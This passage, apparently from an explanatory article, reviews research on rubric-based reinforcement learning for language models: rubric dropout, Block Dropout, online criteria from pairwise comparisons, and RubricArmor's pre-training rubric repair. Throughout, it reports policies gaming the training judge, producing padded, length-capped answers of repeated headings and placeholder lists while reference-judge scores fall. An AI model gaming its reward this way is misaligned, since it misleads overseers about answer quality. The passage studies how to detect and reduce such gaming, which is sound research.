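A single draw can still be badly wrong. Suppose the mask for the bicarbonate question removes the two criteria about the safe dose and the reason for it. The four answers' scores then change from 16, 9, 20 and 7 points to 7, 9, 11 and 7. The advantage of Answer 1, which gives the safe dose, falls from +0.57 to −0.90, while the advantage of Answer 2, which omits it, rises from −0.76 to +0.30. The method relies on later draws to correct such errors.

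The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to questions from outside the training data. The reference judge costs about 20 times as much per word, which makes it too expensive to grade every training answer. It can also be wrong, so the researchers looked for a divergence between the two judges' scores. A consistently strict judge gives lower scores throughout training, but its strictness alone can't make its scores fall while the other judge's scores rise.

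In medicine, the 8-billion-parameter model's reference score peaked at 31.2 near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72. The table shows the reference scores with and without dropout.

| 8B model | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, peak | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| Medicine, average over steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Science, peak | 67.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
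| Science, average over steps 400–600 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, fall from the peak by step 600 | 21.5 | 18.0 | 16.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it, and it mainly protects a trainer who doesn't know when to stop training. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have given a policy that scored 67.5, about 10 points above the late average with half the criteria dropped. Finding the peak requires occasional checks by a reference judge, or a warning signal such as the one Mahmoud and colleagues computed from the policy's own probabilities.

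Without dropout, the science answers from late in training all hit the length limit and consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. With half the criteria dropped, the policy did better on the parts that are harder to fake. At step 600, the reference judge accepted 56% of the criteria that require a comparison, compared with 42% without dropout. The gain was smaller for criteria that require an example, from 60% to 63%.

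Dropping 20% to 50% of the criteria helped in medicine, but dropping 60% did worse than using the unchanged rubric, with a late average of 27.7, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little. Shifting weight toward the criteria on which answers differed most, as POW3R does, also did worse than the unchanged rubric, with an average of 27.0.

The medical gains are hard to distinguish from chance, since nearly every result comes from a single training run. The researchers ran only one dropout setting twice, with the 4B model in medicine. The late averages were 26.2 and 23.1, a larger difference than any gain from dropout in medicine. The science gains for the 8B model are about twice as large, so they are more convincing. Both judges also graded against rubrics, so the scores don't measure whether answers became less appropriate in ways that no criterion covers.

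### Why similar criteria have to go together

Rubrics often have several criteria that cover the same thing. A rubric about nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in small children, has three criteria about how rare it becomes after age five. If the method drops each one independently with 50% probability, all three disappear in only 12.5% of draws. In the other draws, at least one remains, and the same sentence still earns reward.

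Block Dropout, a variant in the same paper, groups criteria with similar wording and drops or keeps each group together, so a requirement that appears $r$ times generally disappears with probability $f$ instead of $f^r$. In all six combinations of subject and model size, the late reference score was 0.8 to 2.8 points higher with Block Dropout than with ordinary dropout. The 2.8-point gain is for the medical 4B model and uses the later of two runs for each method. In the earlier pair of runs, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher. The gains across all six combinations are some evidence for the method, but their size is uncertain.

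### What a policy makes of uncertainty

A firm reacts to uncertain weights because it has to prepare its bid before it knows them, and a bad draw could make it lose the contract. Training, by contrast, adjusts a policy according to the average over many draws, so the policy resembles the worker who is indifferent to risk, for whom the coin toss made no difference.

*Rubric Dropout* includes a calculation that supports this comparison. Let $u$ be an answer's lead over its group's average, in points under the full rubric, and let $d_i$ be the difference between its verdict on criterion $i$ and the group's average verdict. If the method drops each criterion independently, the lead after dropout, $\tilde u$, satisfies

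$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde u] = (1-f)\,u, \qquad \operatorname{Var}[\tilde u] = f(1-f)\sum_i w_i^2 d_i^2 .$$

On average, dropout shrinks every lead by the same proportion, which leaves the policy's incentives unchanged. But it also adds noise, and the amount depends on how the lead is spread across criteria. Suppose two answers each lead by 10 points, one from a single 10-point criterion and the other from ten 1-point criteria (with $d_i = 1$ for each). At 50% dropout, both leads average 5 points, but the first has a standard deviation of 5 and the second only 1.6. Noise slows learning, so the policy should learn a trick that depends on one criterion more slowly than a broad improvement. The researchers offer this as intuition, not as an established mechanism, and dropout would slow a real improvement on one important criterion just as much.

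The calculation also leaves out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which changes the incentives. Suppose a group has only two answers. Answer 1 gets the triage right, for 6 points, and Answer 2 offers five minor reminders worth 1 point each. Under the full rubric, Answer 1 has an advantage of +1. If each criterion instead has a 50% chance of being dropped, ignoring the rule that three must remain, Answer 1 scores higher only when the triage criterion is kept, which happens in 50% of draws. Answer 2 scores higher in 48%, and the rest are ties, so Answer 1's average advantage falls to 0.02.

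The division thus produces something like risk aversion, because an answer does better if its points come from many criteria. The effect is extreme in a group of two and should be weaker in a group of 16. The employer in Ederer and colleagues' model would welcome the resulting balance, but it is less desirable in a medical rubric, where the weighted sum already lets reminders make up for a wrong triage decision. *Rubric Dropout* mentions never dropping certain criteria as a possible remedy, but nobody has tested it.

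### Writing new criteria during training

Random dropping uses only existing criteria. Adding new ones changes the average reward, so it can redirect a policy regardless of its risk preference.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds criteria as the policy changes. Before each update, a language model compares eight pairs of answers to the same prompt. Each pair has one answer from the current policy and one from either the original model or the policy one step earlier. The language model lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. After merging duplicates, it adds about eight criteria to the human-written rubric.

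One of their examples is a question about testing for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility gets full marks, and so does one that adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Comparing the two answers could produce a criterion that separates them.

They also give a mathematical reason to expect an improvement. If true quality is a weighted sum of criteria and the rubric omits some of them, the error in the average training update is at most a constant times the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion lowers that limit. But a criterion unrelated to quality adds its own error, and the model that writes the criteria can make mistakes.

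The table shows how often a judge preferred Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers to a comparison model's on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two sets of general requests.

| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| With the same general criteria added to every rubric | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% |
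| With new criteria from comparisons with the original model | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
| With new criteria from comparisons with the previous policy | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

After adjusting for length, the 8.6-point rise from 46.4% to 55.0% shrinks to 2.4 points, and the gain from the human-written rubrics disappears. On this adjusted measure, comparisons with the previous policy did no better than a fixed list of general criteria. Training on science and mathematics rubrics gave 38.1% accuracy on the GPQA-Diamond science test with the new criteria and 36.2% without them.

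Many of the new criteria target gaming, such as one against listing too many items. But Rezaei and colleagues didn't track a reference judge during training, so we can't tell how much of the modest improvement in answers came from less gaming.

### Repairing a rubric before training

Online criteria can address a trick only after it has appeared in the policy's answers. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, RubricArmor, that looks for tricks before training begins. A language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but is still bad. For a question about the capital of France, the answer might name Paris but place it in Asia. If a separate judge confirms that the defect is serious, another model revises the rubric. The revision is accepted only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria are intact.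 The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

To test the rubrics, the researchers scored pairs of answers for which the better one was already known. Averaged over nine test sets, the better answer scored higher 77.1% of the time with RubricArmor's rubrics, 74.0% with the iterative method from *Chasing the Tail*, and 70.1% with rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question.

Writing out the bad answer was important. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects, and 72.8% when it wrote an answer that met the rubric without trying to make it bad. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, with 4.7 criteria instead of 4.4 on one group of tests, so most repairs seem to have sharpened existing criteria.

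Better rubrics also produced better policies. Yang and colleagues trained three small models on 2,000 user requests, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. On length-adjusted AlpacaEval, it raised the smallest model's score from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for *Chasing the Tail*. For the newest model, the lead was only 0.3 points. RubricArmor led in every comparison that adjusted for length or style, which is indirect evidence of less padding, but the experiments didn't measure reward hacking itself.

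The method makes it easier to list the ways an answer can mislead, because an attacking model searches for them and the rubric's author doesn't have to think of them all. But it finds only those that the attacking model can invent and the quality judge can recognise, so a policy in training may still find one that seven rounds of attack missed.

### Free to change the rules

European public buyers must treat bidders equally, so they can't compare two bids, notice a difference and then write a criterion that rewards it. An official could use such a criterion to hand the contract to a favourite, and the other firms would have prepared their bids for different rules. Trainers don't owe equal treatment to the answers they score, so this duty doesn't stop them from hiding or changing a rubric.

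A trainer who changes the rubric during training still needs a fixed measure of quality, such as the full rubric or a reference judge, because a changing reward can rise or fall even when the answers stay the same.
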